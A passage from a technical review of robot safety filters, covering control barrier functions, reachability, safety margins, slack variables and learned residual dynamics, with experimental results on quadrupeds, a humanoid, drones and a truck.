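$$\min_{|w|\le\bar w}Q(s,a,w)\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,V(s),\qquad Q(s,a,w)=\min\{\ell(s),V(f(s,a,w))\}$$

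with $0\le\eta<1$. A network estimates $Q$ directly, so the filter needs no formula for the robot's motion. An adversary trained against many different policies supplies the worst $w$ for each candidate action.

All the evidence for the Q-CBF filter comes from simulation. With this filter, a simulated Go2 under forces of up to 50 N stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent of trials with the switching filter and 16 per cent with no filter. The switching filter also switched policies so often that the robot made little progress. However, the trials favoured the Q-CBF filter because they used the same adversary that the filter uses to check actions. The stress test of the gameplay filter suggests that an adversary trained against the finished filter could cause more failures.

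*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines safety to include finishing the task, so a robot can't count as safe by doing nothing. A Go2 has to jump a 25 cm gap, land, and stay upright on the far side. Training first finds the landing states from which the robot can remain safe indefinitely, then the earlier states from which it can reach one of those landings. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, with forces of up to 30 N.

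| Filter's requirement | No failure | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and remain safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The second filter's guarantee ended when the robot arrived, so the robot often jumped across and then fell. The third filter avoided this and was no less safe than the filter under which the robot stayed behind. Oh and colleagues show the Go2 making the jump and staying upright on hardware, so the learned behaviour can work on the real robot. They don't report the number of attempts, so its success rate there is unknown.

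### A limit on total disturbance

A bound on each step's disturbance has to cover the largest push, so the calculation assumes that a push of that size could come at every step. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) instead measure the least total disturbance that would make the robot fail under its fallback policy, which they call the least-effort adversarial potential (LEAP).

In the balance example, a robot 3 cm off centre fails if the next push exceeds 1.5 cm. Several smaller pushes would have to total more than that to make it fail, so its LEAP is 1.5 cm. LEAP is also much higher for a robot driving away from a wall than for one driving towards it at the same distance, because pushing the first robot into the wall would take far more effort.

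In simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross a crowd in which people could briefly swerve towards it. A robust reachability filter allowed too many collisions when its disturbance bound was small and limited the robot's progress too much when the bound was large. The LEAP filter balanced safety and progress better than the reachability filter did at any bound the team tried. In another simulated task, the team added motor delay that was absent from training. The reachability filter handled moderate delays, but its performance dropped sharply with long ones.

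The hardware test used a Go2, modelled as a unicycle, and a small Crazyflie drone. Training assumed that the drone would fly straight at constant speed, but the real drone made random turns towards the Go2. In one run with an ordinary reachability filter, the drone turned into the Go2's path and the two collided. The LEAP filter avoided the collision in the run shown for comparison. The ordinary filter assumed no disturbance, so its collision is not evidence against worst-case reachability. The robust version had the second-best results on hardware, after LEAP. Because So and colleagues do not state the number of trials in their description, it is hard to tell how reliable this ranking is.

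A budget for total disturbance suits rare, large disturbances better than a permanent modelling error. If the real motors add an error of 0.1 cm at every step, a budget of 1.5 cm runs out after 15 steps, even though the robot in the balance example could correct such an error forever. The guarantee also applies only to the exact LEAP value. The filter uses a network's estimate of that value, and So and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may not converge to it.

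### Running the full simulator on the robot

The Shield-Loco filter of Shirwatkar and colleagues changes where a robot puts its feet to avoid collisions. Three times a second during operation, it simulates the whole robot over the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the footstep plan in each of three rounds and combines them, giving the best ones the most weight. The walking policy meanwhile keeps updating 50 times a second, so a slow search does not leave the robot without control.

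In simulation, this filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with either unicycle-based filter. Shirwatkar and colleagues also report fewer violations on a real Go2. Collisions still occur, partly because the policy does not always place the feet where the plan puts them. The filter also needs to know the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, so it does not protect against objects that the robot's sensors miss.

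*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compute a barrier function while the robot is running. For each candidate action, the program simulates a backup policy under several random disturbances and records the worst result. The simulator can be a physics engine or a learned world model. Because no network stores the safe set, an engineer who measures lower friction can enter the new value in the simulator and use the corrected safety filter without retraining.

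But random draws can miss the worst disturbance. In the balance example with a bound of 1 cm, if each simulation applies one constant disturbance drawn uniformly from the permitted range, the largest push to one side in ten draws averages 0.82 cm. The filter would then place the edge of the safe set at about 2.4 cm instead of 2 cm. The simulations also cover a limited time, so they miss a failure that happens just after they end. Full simulation removes the tracking error of a simplified model, but not any difference between the simulator and the robot.

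### Disturbances outside the bound

Suppose the engineer in the balance example sets the bound on pushes at 0.5 cm, so the filter is designed to keep the robot within 3 cm of the middle, but real pushes reach 1 cm. If a 1 cm push comes at every step, a robot at 3 cm moves to 3.5, 4.25 and 5.4 cm, and falls on the fourth step. If only one comes, the robot moves to 3.5 cm and then back to 3.25 and 2.9 cm. The guarantee stops holding at the first oversized push in both cases, but the robot falls only when the pushes continue.

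This may explain how the real quadrupeds withstood tugs more than twice as strong as the forces used in training. A person's tug is usually short and rarely hits the worst point from the worst direction. Low friction, weak motors and constant delay last much longer, so surviving a 120 N tug is weak evidence that the same filter can handle them.

The kind of disturbance matters as much as its size. The gameplay filter's adversary could push the torso, but it could not make a foot slide, delay a command or corrupt a joint reading. Some missing effects resemble a push, such as gravity on a slope. At 15 degrees, gravity pulls a 12 kg robot downhill with about 30 N, which is within the adversary's 50 N limit. This may have helped the S40 cross ground its training had not included.

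A limited push on the torso does not reproduce the effect of a sliding foot, which takes away the force the robot needs to recover. This is consistent with the simulations that accompanied the oiled-tarp trials, in which a reachability filter without an online error estimate did little to prevent collisions.

Engineers can also let the adversary change friction, motor strength and timing. Nguyen and colleagues include such effects in their general definition of a disturbance, although their experiments used only forces on the torso. Allowing more kinds of disturbance would cover more of the sim-to-real gap, but it would also shrink the safe set and give the adversary more combinations to search. Because a learned adversary can miss the worst case, Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on their filter alone when a robot's failure could be catastrophic.

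## How large a safety margin absorbs the gap, and what does it cost?

Engineers can add a margin to an existing constraint to protect a robot from model error without recomputing its safe set. With this method, called constraint tightening, the robot enforces a stricter limit than the real one, so a moderate error uses up the margin instead of causing a violation.

### The standard margin

Suppose a filter enforces $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h$ according to its model. The real state changes at a rate that differs from the model's by at most $D$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of state. The real $h$ can then fall faster than the model predicts by at most $LD$:

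$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h-LD$$

The right-hand side is zero at $h=-LD/\alpha$, so the filter keeps the real robot only within $h\ge-LD/\alpha$. To keep it within $h\ge 0$, engineers apply the condition to $h-LD/\alpha$ instead of $h$.

For a slow robot near a wall, $h$ is the distance to the wall, so $L=1$. If the robot can approach up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, the required margin is 0.1 m at $\alpha=1$ per second and 0.2 m at $\alpha=0.5$. A lower $\alpha$ requires a larger margin because the filter corrects an error in $h$ more slowly.

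A higher $\alpha$ allows a smaller margin but requires the robot to brake harder. The condition limits the approach speed to $\alpha h$, so a robot at the limit must decelerate at $\alpha$ times its speed. With a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes that deliver 4 m/s², $\alpha$ can be at most 2 per second, so the margin must be at least 0.05 m.

The error $D$ may also depend on $\alpha$. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose filter used a simplified model of the body. An ordinary barrier filter prevented about half of the collisions at every $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 per second. A filter with an added robustness term did better, and relatively low values of $\alpha$ gave better results. Slower approaches are probably easier for the whole body to follow, which would reduce $D$.

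Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, proved a general version of the $LD/\alpha$ result. They call a set input-to-state safe if, under a disturbance, the robot stays within a slightly larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. Engineers already added buffers for sensing errors in narrow lanes and for late reactions in flying robots, but according to the paper, no existing work let them estimate the buffer's size.

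The "input" in "input-to-state safety" is the disturbance, not the robot's command. For this reason, *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the term "disturbance-to-state safety" instead, and it traces controllers with this property back to 2006. The older name is still used, for example in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025).

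### Where engineers can put the margin

The margin can also be added to the barrier condition, so that the filter enforces $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h+LD$. If the margin is constant, this is the same filter as before, with $LD/\alpha$ subtracted from $h$, since $-\alpha(h-LD/\alpha)=-\alpha h+LD$. An extra term $b$ on the right moves the edge of the safe set inwards by $b/\alpha$, so the term $L\Delta T$ for motion between control steps moves it by $L\Delta T/\alpha$. For delay, a filter that predicts the robot's motion needs a margin only for the unknown part of the delay.

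Another version does not need the size of the disturbance in advance. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, start from the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h+\frac{G^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the action changes $h$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of caution. A disturbance of size $\delta$ in the action lowers $dh/dt$ by at most $G\delta$. Since $G^2/\varepsilon-G\delta$ is never below $-\varepsilon\delta^2/4$, the robot stays within $h\ge-\varepsilon\delta^2/(4\alpha)$. A small $\varepsilon$ gives a strong guarantee but pushes the robot away from the edge even when it is far from danger. Their tunable version lets $\varepsilon$ grow with $h$, so that the extra caution fades with distance.

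Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The tube-based version adds a feedback controller that pulls the real robot back towards the plan, which keeps it within a tube around the planned path. The planner tightens its limits by the tube's radius.

In the balance example from the previous section, the weight shift grows by half at every step, the robot can correct it by up to 2 cm, and the robot falls if the shift exceeds 6 cm. Suppose the feedback subtracts the current deviation from the plan. The deviation then halves at each step before the next push arrives, so with pushes of up to 0.5 cm it stays within a tube of radius 1 cm. The planner must keep the planned shift within 5 cm and reserve 1 cm of correction for the feedback. With pushes of up to 1 cm, the feedback needs the full 2 cm of correction, which leaves none for the planner.

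The safety margin can be built into the cost budget. In the worked bound for domain randomization, the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by up to 9.9, so training to a budget of 15.1 would keep the robot within its real budget of 25. However, a lower budget does not control where the policy reduces its cost. The policy might take fewer risks on carpet, where the simulator is accurate, and still brake late on tile. SPiDR's penalty partly avoids this problem because it raises the cost where the simulators disagree.

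Engineers can also add the margin to the collision shapes by enlarging the robot or the obstacles in the model, as Miller and colleagues did with AIREC's wheelchair. This works with almost any planner, policy or filter. But the enlargement is usually the same in every direction and at every speed, even though a robot driving alongside a wall needs less room than one driving towards it.

### Nine margins on a truck

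Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) varied the safety margin on a real heavy truck and reported both safety and performance in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s until that vehicle braked hard. They streamed a recording of the braking vehicle to the truck's controller, so the emergency was the same in every run. The barrier value $h$ was the distance between the vehicles minus a required distance that depended on both speeds.

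The barrier filter kept $h$ above zero in simulation but consistently failed to on the real truck, because the truck's acceleration lagged behind the commands. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s². When the team added the recorded difference to the simulation, the filter failed there too.

They then added the robustness term with $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0e^{\lambda h}$ and drove three runs at each of nine settings. The last column shows how far beyond the intended 25 m the truck stayed back before the braking began.

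| $\varepsilon_0$ | $\lambda$ | Guaranteed lowest $h$ | Measured lowest $h$ | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 m | 3.0 m | 6.2 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 m | −0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |
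| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 m | −1.0 m | 2.2 m |

All five settings that added at least 4.3 m kept the required distance, and all four that added 3.5 m or less broke it. This truck therefore needed about 4 m of extra distance, a sixth of the normal gap, to stay safe in this braking manoeuvre. The strength of a setting's guarantee did not predict whether it would work. The setting with the strongest guarantee fell short of the required distance by the most, while one that guaranteed only $h\ge-202.5$ m succeeded.

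The standard margin is also a poor guide here. At 16 m/s, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² changes $dh/dt$ by about 1.6 m/s. With the team's error bound of 4.5 m/s² and $\alpha=0.1$ per second, $LD/\alpha$ is 71 m. The formula allows for an error that stays at its maximum indefinitely, whereas a late brake causes a large error only while the command is changing.

### Choosing the size

Only a worst-case bound supports a guarantee for every disturbance within it, but it can make the robot far more cautious than necessary. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports that a filter with worst-case constraints was overly conservative in experiments with simulated disturbances. Another filter was less cautious because it learned the error during operation, but it broke the safety limit when the disturbance varied over time.

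Setting the margin at a quantile of measured errors makes it smaller and gives it a stated failure rate. It is safer to take the quantile over runs than over control steps. An error margin set at the 99th percentile over all control steps will be exceeded about once in a hundred steps, or every five seconds at twenty steps a second. If the engineer instead records the worst error in each of 99 hardware runs, the 95th smallest of these errors will cover the whole of a new run under the same conditions with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

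The margin itself can change the robot's operating conditions. A smaller margin lets the robot drive faster or closer to obstacles, which may produce larger errors than those recorded. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) addresses this circular problem with a method that starts from a worst-case margin and lowers it only when data from the current run support a smaller one. The paper reports tests on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per filter.

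| Filter | Average margin, share of worst case | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% |
| Certified margin, least cautious version | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Worst-case margin | 1 | 54.4 s | 0.0% |

A broken condition means that $h$ fell faster than the filter allows, which does not necessarily cause a collision. The full margin added 12 per cent to the mission time compared with no margin, and half the margin prevented about two thirds of the violations.

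Quantile tracking adjusts the margin so that errors exceed it in about 30 per cent of steps over a long run, but the risk at a single step can be higher. In 65.5 per cent of quantile-tracking runs, the chance of exceeding the margin at the next step rose above 30 per cent at least once, while the certified margins kept it below 30 per cent in every run. A 30 per cent risk per step is still too high to guarantee a safe mission. The certification method also allows a 20 per cent chance of a wrong certificate at this setting, and the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100 per cent within five steps of the earliest possible switch to a smaller margin.

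Hand tuning needs no model of the error and may quickly find a margin that sacrifices little performance. But the engineer finds the safe limit by exceeding it, as the truck did at four of its nine settings. The tuned margin also applies only to the conditions of the tuning runs, so a truck tuned on dry asphalt may need a margin of more than 4 m in the rain.

### Blocked passages and filters with no answer

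Adding separate margins together can block a robot from places it could pass through. Suppose a robot needs 0.1 m for model error, 0.1 m for delay and 0.05 m for sensing, and its engineers enlarge every obstacle by the total of 0.25 m. If the robot is 0.6 m wide, it has only 0.2 m on each side in a doorway 1 m wide, so it can't go through. It could have passed slowly, since it needs less room for delay at low speed.

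A margin can also prevent the contact that a task requires. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a force limit on a soft robot at three levels of caution. The paper's safety measure is 0 at the maximum force, and in simulation it stayed at 1 when the robot avoided all contact.

| Level of caution | Lowest value in simulation | Lowest value on hardware |
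|---|---|---|
| No filter | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three levels of caution kept the real force within the limit. But at medium caution, the real robot had less than half the margin that the simulation predicted, and at high caution it barely touched its surroundings.

The most serious cost arises when no action satisfies the filter. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with 5 cm to spare on each side, with $\alpha=1$ per second and $LD=0.1$ m/s. For each wall, the tightened condition requires

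$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-0.05+0.1=0.05\text{ m/s}$$

so the robot would have to move away from both walls at once. Stopping does not help, because a standing robot has $dh/dt=0$. Without the margin, the filter would have let it drive straight on.

Testing a filter only on robots that can stop instantly can hide this problem. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) compared filters on several simulated systems. Two of these, a point robot and an arm, stopped instantly at a command of zero. They had no collisions and always had an admissible action in all 100 trials, with every filter and parameter setting tested. A robot with inertia also had no collisions at cautious settings, but more aggressive settings led to collisions, and the filter sometimes found no admissible action.

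### What slack gives up

A program that finds no admissible action still has to send the motors something. A common solution is a slack variable $\sigma$, which lets the filter relax its condition at a price $p$:

$$\min_{a',\,\sigma\ge0}\|a'-\pi_{\text{task}}(s)\|^2+p\,\sigma^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}(s,a')\ge-\alpha h+LD-\sigma$$

With slack, the problem always has a solution, but the safety guarantee is weaker. A slack of up to $\sigma$ has the same effect as additional model error, so the robot is only guaranteed to stay within $h\ge-\sigma/\alpha$. If the filter needs a slack of 0.05 m/s at every step and $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot can end up 5 cm past the real limit. The problem sets no upper bound on $\sigma$.

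The filter may also use slack when it could satisfy the condition without it. Suppose the robot must slow by 1 m/s to satisfy the condition, and can. With a squared penalty $p\sigma^2$, the optimal solution still leaves a slack of $1/(1+p)$, or about 0.01 m/s at $p=100$. A large enough linear penalty on $\sigma$ avoids this. Engineers can log the slack during hardware trials to see how often the filter relaxed the condition.

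### Negative barrier values without a collision

Hardware tests of a learned barrier show why a physical buffer can still help after the filter's own condition fails. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, built a filter for robots that discover obstacles as they drive. Its barrier is

$$h(s\mid o)=d(s\mid o)-r(s\mid o),\qquad r\ge0$$

where $o$ is the current map of the surroundings, $d$ is the distance to the nearest mapped obstacle, and $r$ is a correction for the robot's limited ability to turn or brake. A neural network learns this correction, known as the residual, from reachability solutions. Since $r$ cannot be negative, an error in the network can never make a mapped obstacle look safe. It can still make the robot turn too late.

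The team trained the barrier on maps of a simulated warehouse and put it on a delivery robot without further training. The robot drove forward at constant speed and could avoid obstacles only by steering. The team tested each method in ten trials with randomly placed obstacles. With the filter, the robot reached its goal in all 10 trials. The planner that the filter supervised succeeded in 2 trials without the filter, and the best unfiltered planner succeeded in 7. The difference between 10 and 7 could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx0.21$), but the difference between 10 and 2 is much harder to explain by chance.

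The barrier value occasionally dropped slightly below zero in these trials, which the team attributes to model mismatch and measurement noise. A small buffer around the obstacles prevented a collision. Derajić (2026) adds in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that no guarantee applies while the value is negative, because the robot has already left its predicted safe set. The filter quickly brought the value back above zero, but its design did not guarantee this recovery because it used slack.

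*CN-CBF* (2026) also reports small negative barrier values, for a delivery robot among pedestrians, and attributes the lack of a collision to a buffer in the distance function. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports negative values too, but its robot avoided pedestrians in all ten trials in which one or two people deliberately stepped into its path. Its filter was trained with the robot and pedestrians modelled a few centimetres larger than their real size. The paper attributes the negative values to tyre slip, the motors and late, noisy perception, and rules out the possibility that the filter had no admissible actions left.

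None of these trials compared buffer sizes, so they show that the chosen buffers were enough on these robots but not how much smaller they could have been. They also suggest that $h<0$ is a useful early warning, because a check for collisions alone would count all of these runs as successes even though the robots had already used part of the margin.

### Gaps that no fixed margin covers

A fixed margin covers an error only if the error has a limit, and some errors grow with speed. If a robot can brake at only 2 m/s² but its model assumes 4 m/s², it needs an extra 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s and an extra 2 m to stop from 4 m/s, so a margin chosen at the lower speed is too small at the higher one. Engineers can increase the margin with speed or use the lower deceleration in the barrier function.

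Other errors grow once the robot leaves the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames give an example with the motion

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+x^2u$$

and the limit $x\le2$. With no command and no disturbance, $x$ always moves towards zero, so the robot is safe. But a constant disturbance of 1 in $u$ makes $x$ grow without limit from 2, because its effect increases with $x^2$. No buffer beyond $x=2$ would stop it, however wide. A limit that kept $x$ below 1 would, because the pull towards zero is stronger than the disturbance there, but it would give up half of the range between 0 and 2. Adding the feedback $u=-x^2$ instead keeps $x$ below 2.25 under the same disturbance, so changing the controller costs the robot much less of its range than enlarging the margin.

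If delay makes a force loop oscillate with growing swings, or a position estimate drifts, a larger margin only postpones the failure. A margin also cannot cover an undetected obstacle, because a margin wide enough to do so would leave most robots unable to move indoors.

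## Can a robot correct its safety filter while it runs?

A fixed margin has to cover every error the engineers expect, even when the model is accurate. But a robot can measure how far its real motion departs from the model's prediction. This difference is called the residual dynamics. If the filter includes an estimate of the residual dynamics, the margin only has to cover the error in that estimate.

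Write the real motion as

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f(s,a)+d$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ the residual. If the robot's estimate $\hat d$ is wrong by at most $D$, the filter requires

$$\nabla h\cdot\big(f(s,a)+\hat d\,\big)\ge-\alpha h+LD$$

The left side is the predicted $dh/dt$ with the correction included. The slow robot in the previous section needed a margin of 0.1 m from the wall at $\alpha=1$ per second, because it might approach up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. If the measured excess is 0.03 ± 0.01 m/s, a margin of 0.04 m is enough.

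### What each kind of estimate guarantees

Engineers who use an adaptive-parameter filter assume that they know the form of the error and lack only a few constants, such as the mass of a payload. Robust versions start with a range of possible values and discard those that the measurements rule out. If the form is right and the constants never change, the true values stay in the range and the robot stays safe. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA-CBF* that the range shrinks as data arrive but doesn't widen again when the dynamics change. If the filter has discarded the values for heavy payloads, it doesn't restore them when someone puts a heavy box on the robot.

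Gaussian process regression needs no formula for the error. It predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which grows where data are scarce. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use it to learn the error in $dh/dt$, which is a single number and therefore easier to learn than the full motion. The filter allows for errors of up to $\beta$ standard deviations. They prove that the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $h$ is a valid barrier function for the real robot, the noise is bounded and the error is smooth enough. The proof uses

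$$\beta=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\kappa\,\ln^3\frac{N+1}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of measurements, $B$ bounds the size of the error function and $\kappa$ measures how much the data can reveal. With 100 measurements, $\delta=0.05$ and $\kappa=1$, $\beta$ is at least 360. Few robots could move under a margin of 360 standard deviations, so the theorem is better support for the design than for any practical setting. The tests used a simulated car with adaptive cruise control.

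A neural network can learn more complicated errors, but it doesn't provide an error bound. The filter in *Neural Barriers* retrains its network twice a second and updates a conformal error bound ten times a second, giving recent errors more weight. In one simulated test, a disturbance alternately pulled a robot towards an obstacle and pushed it away.

| Filter | Time with $h<0$ | Average distance from obstacle |
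|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Adaptive parameters, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural residual, approximate error bound | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural residual, proven error bound | 0% | 2.62 m |

The approximate bound, which estimates the true residual from differences between successive measurements, gave the useful result. The version with the proven bound kept the robot even further away than the worst-case filter did, so the caution added by the proven bound outweighed the benefit of learning. The team designed the approximate bound to cover the true residual only 60 per cent of the time. The robot stayed safe in all ten trials, but a 60 per cent target gives little assurance about the next one. The team raised the target to 90 per cent for flights with a real 38 g drone in a strong artificial wind.

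### Choosing among thousands of models

The filter by AL-Sunni and colleagues needs no training. It keeps a bank of candidate models, each with a different combination of wind, drag and payload, and checks at every step how well each one predicted the last few movements. It then enforces the barrier condition for the best model, or for every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the best. This guarantees safety if at least one retained model's prediction of $h$ is no more optimistic than the truth, and if some action satisfies the filter. Nobody knows in advance how large the tolerance must be to retain such a model. Keeping the whole bank removes this uncertainty but makes the filter a worst-case one again.

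The comparison used a simulated drone that carried an unknown payload through five gates while the wind reversed without warning. The drone started from the same 26 points with each filter.

| Filter | Runs without collision | Runs that also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true values | 100% | 100% |
| Best model in the bank | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive parameters | 88% | 88% |
| Direct force estimate, $\mathcal{L}_1$ method | 69% | 62% |
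| Direct force estimate, disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Worst-case bound | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter avoided collisions only because the drone left the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The comparison somewhat favours the bank, because its models included the payload's effect on the controls and those of the adaptive baselines did not. Every collision under an adaptive baseline followed the filter finding no admissible action and passing the task policy's command through unchanged. A safer response in those cases might have narrowed the gap between the baselines and the bank.

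On hardware, a small Crazyflie drone flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The filter had a bank of 250,000 combinations of sideways force and used only the best one. The safety function $h$ stayed at or above zero in all eight flights with the bank, but fell below zero in six of eight with a fixed model.

### Estimating a disturbance bound from recent motion

A robot can also estimate only the size of the error and use a reachability filter to guard against the worst error of that size. Lin and colleagues did this for the quadruped that later crossed the oiled tarp. Using the unicycle model, they solved for the exact safe set on a grid for 1,000 random obstacle layouts, each with its own disturbance bound. They then trained a network to predict the safety value from the robot's position, a LiDAR scan and the bound.

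While the robot runs, software compares the robot's measured position with the position the simple model predicts from two seconds earlier. It divides the difference by two seconds to get an average disturbance in metres per second. The software collects these estimates over the last two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. It treats turning errors the same way.

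Because the network makes its own errors, Lin and colleagues calibrated it on layouts it had not seen. It overestimated the safety value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1 per cent of cases, so the filter intervenes once the predicted value drops to 0.49 m. In simulation, they tested what each part contributes, with 100 trials per entry and friction and payload near the limits of the controllers' training.

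| Filter | Success, naive planner | Success, sampling planner | Success, ABS running policy | Time filter was active, naive planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 72% | 75% | 0% |
| No disturbance estimate | 21% | 78% | 40% | 61% |
| No calibration | 45% | 90% | 81% | 28% |
| Full | 91% | 100% | 91% | 47% |

The naive planner is the hardest test of the filter. Without the disturbance estimate, the filter barely helped this planner, even though it was active more often than the version with the estimate. It probably made the wrong corrections at the wrong times, and acting more often would not have fixed that.

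The full filter slowed the running policy from an average of 1.67 m/s to 0.94 m/s on the normal floor of the hardware course. In narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to turn off the calibration and ignore LiDAR readings outside a quarter circle in front of the robot. They note that latency and poor position estimates can look like disturbances, which may make the filter so cautious that the robot stalls.

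### SHIELD on a humanoid

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) learns which errors a Unitree G1 humanoid tends to make, whereas a bound treats all errors below a certain size as equally possible. The filter changes only the velocity command sent to the walking policy, so it can use a simple model in which the robot moves exactly as commanded. A real humanoid lags and drifts, so the filter has to learn how far its motion differs from the command.

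They recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking on the real robot for each of two policies, Unitree's built-in controller and one they had trained in simulation. They then trained a generative network on the tracking error, which is the difference between commanded and actual motion. Given the last four states and commands, the network produces random samples of the next error, and the filter uses their average to correct the command. If the robot tends to drift left at 0.05 m/s, the filter adds 0.05 m/s to the right.

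The filter also enforces a barrier condition in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{k+1})\big]\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_k)$$

Because $h$ curves, the average $h$ over the possible next positions is lower than $h$ at their midpoint. The filter therefore subtracts a term that grows with the spread of the samples in the direction of the nearest obstacle. Uncertainty about movement parallel to the obstacle does not increase this term.

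An expectation still allows individual steps to go badly. Yang and colleagues use an earlier theorem to bound the probability $P$ that the robot leaves the safe set at any of the next $K$ steps. With $m=(1-\eta)^K h(s_0)$, it is

$$P\le e^{m/\delta}\left(\frac{\sigma^2K}{m\delta+\sigma^2K}\right)^{(m\delta+\sigma^2K)/\delta^2}$$

The bound assumes that the variance of $h$ at each step is at most $\sigma^2$ and that $h$ never ends a step more than $\delta$ below its expected value. The team estimated $\sigma^2$ from the recorded walking and based $\delta$ on the length of a footstep, since even a fall can carry the body only a limited distance in one step.

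For example, with $K=10$, $\eta=0.05$, $\sigma=0.05$ and $\delta=0.2$, a robot that starts at $h=1$ has at most a 3.5 per cent chance of leaving the safe set. If it starts at $h=0.5$, the chance is at most 33 per cent. In practice, the software calculates the value of $\eta$ that achieves a permitted risk, and repeats this every $K$ steps.

These risks add up over a longer run. The team's simulations used intervals of $K=10$ steps of 0.01 s, so one run of 2,000 steps contained 200 intervals. A permitted risk of 0.1 per cent per interval limits the risk for the whole run to 20 per cent. At 1 per cent per interval, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and is therefore uninformative. The simulated robot left the safe set far less often than the permitted risk allowed.

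In controlled hardware tests, Yang and colleagues compared three approaches to getting the G1 past fixed obstacles without touching them, using only its own sensors. When the robot just followed a planned path, tracking errors kept it from clearing the obstacle completely. With an ordinary barrier filter that ignored the tracking error, the robot either collided or, at a more cautious setting, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it cleared the obstacle, and the results with several obstacles were similar. The paper gives no trial counts, so the comparison shows that the correction can work but not how reliably. The proof of the barrier condition covers only one obstacle.

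Outdoors, the robot avoided pedestrians while an operator steered it directly at them, and moved away when people approached it.

SHIELD can adapt only in a limited way, because its network's weights are fixed before deployment and only the inputs change as the robot walks. The network can recognize a kind of drift that was in the recordings, but it would have to extrapolate on an oily floor that was not in the six minutes of data. The robot also queries the network only 0.83 times a second, although it filters commands 100 times a second. The network takes the unfiltered command as input. In the recordings the robot carried out that command, but near an obstacle the filter changes it, so the predictions may be least accurate when the filter intervenes.

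### A policy that keeps learning

The policy can also be trained further after transfer, which removes the need for a separate filter but could lead the policy to violate its safety constraint. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues trained a policy for a KUKA arm in a widely randomized simulator, with a limit on the cost of reaching the arm's joint limits. They then continued training on the real arm with the cost limit cut to a tenth of its value in simulation, to discourage risky exploration.

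To stop the policy from forgetting what it had learned, they added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{sim}}\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a network weight, $\theta_i^{\text{sim}}$ is its value after simulation, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's actions in the simulator. Weights with a large $F_i$ can therefore change only a little.

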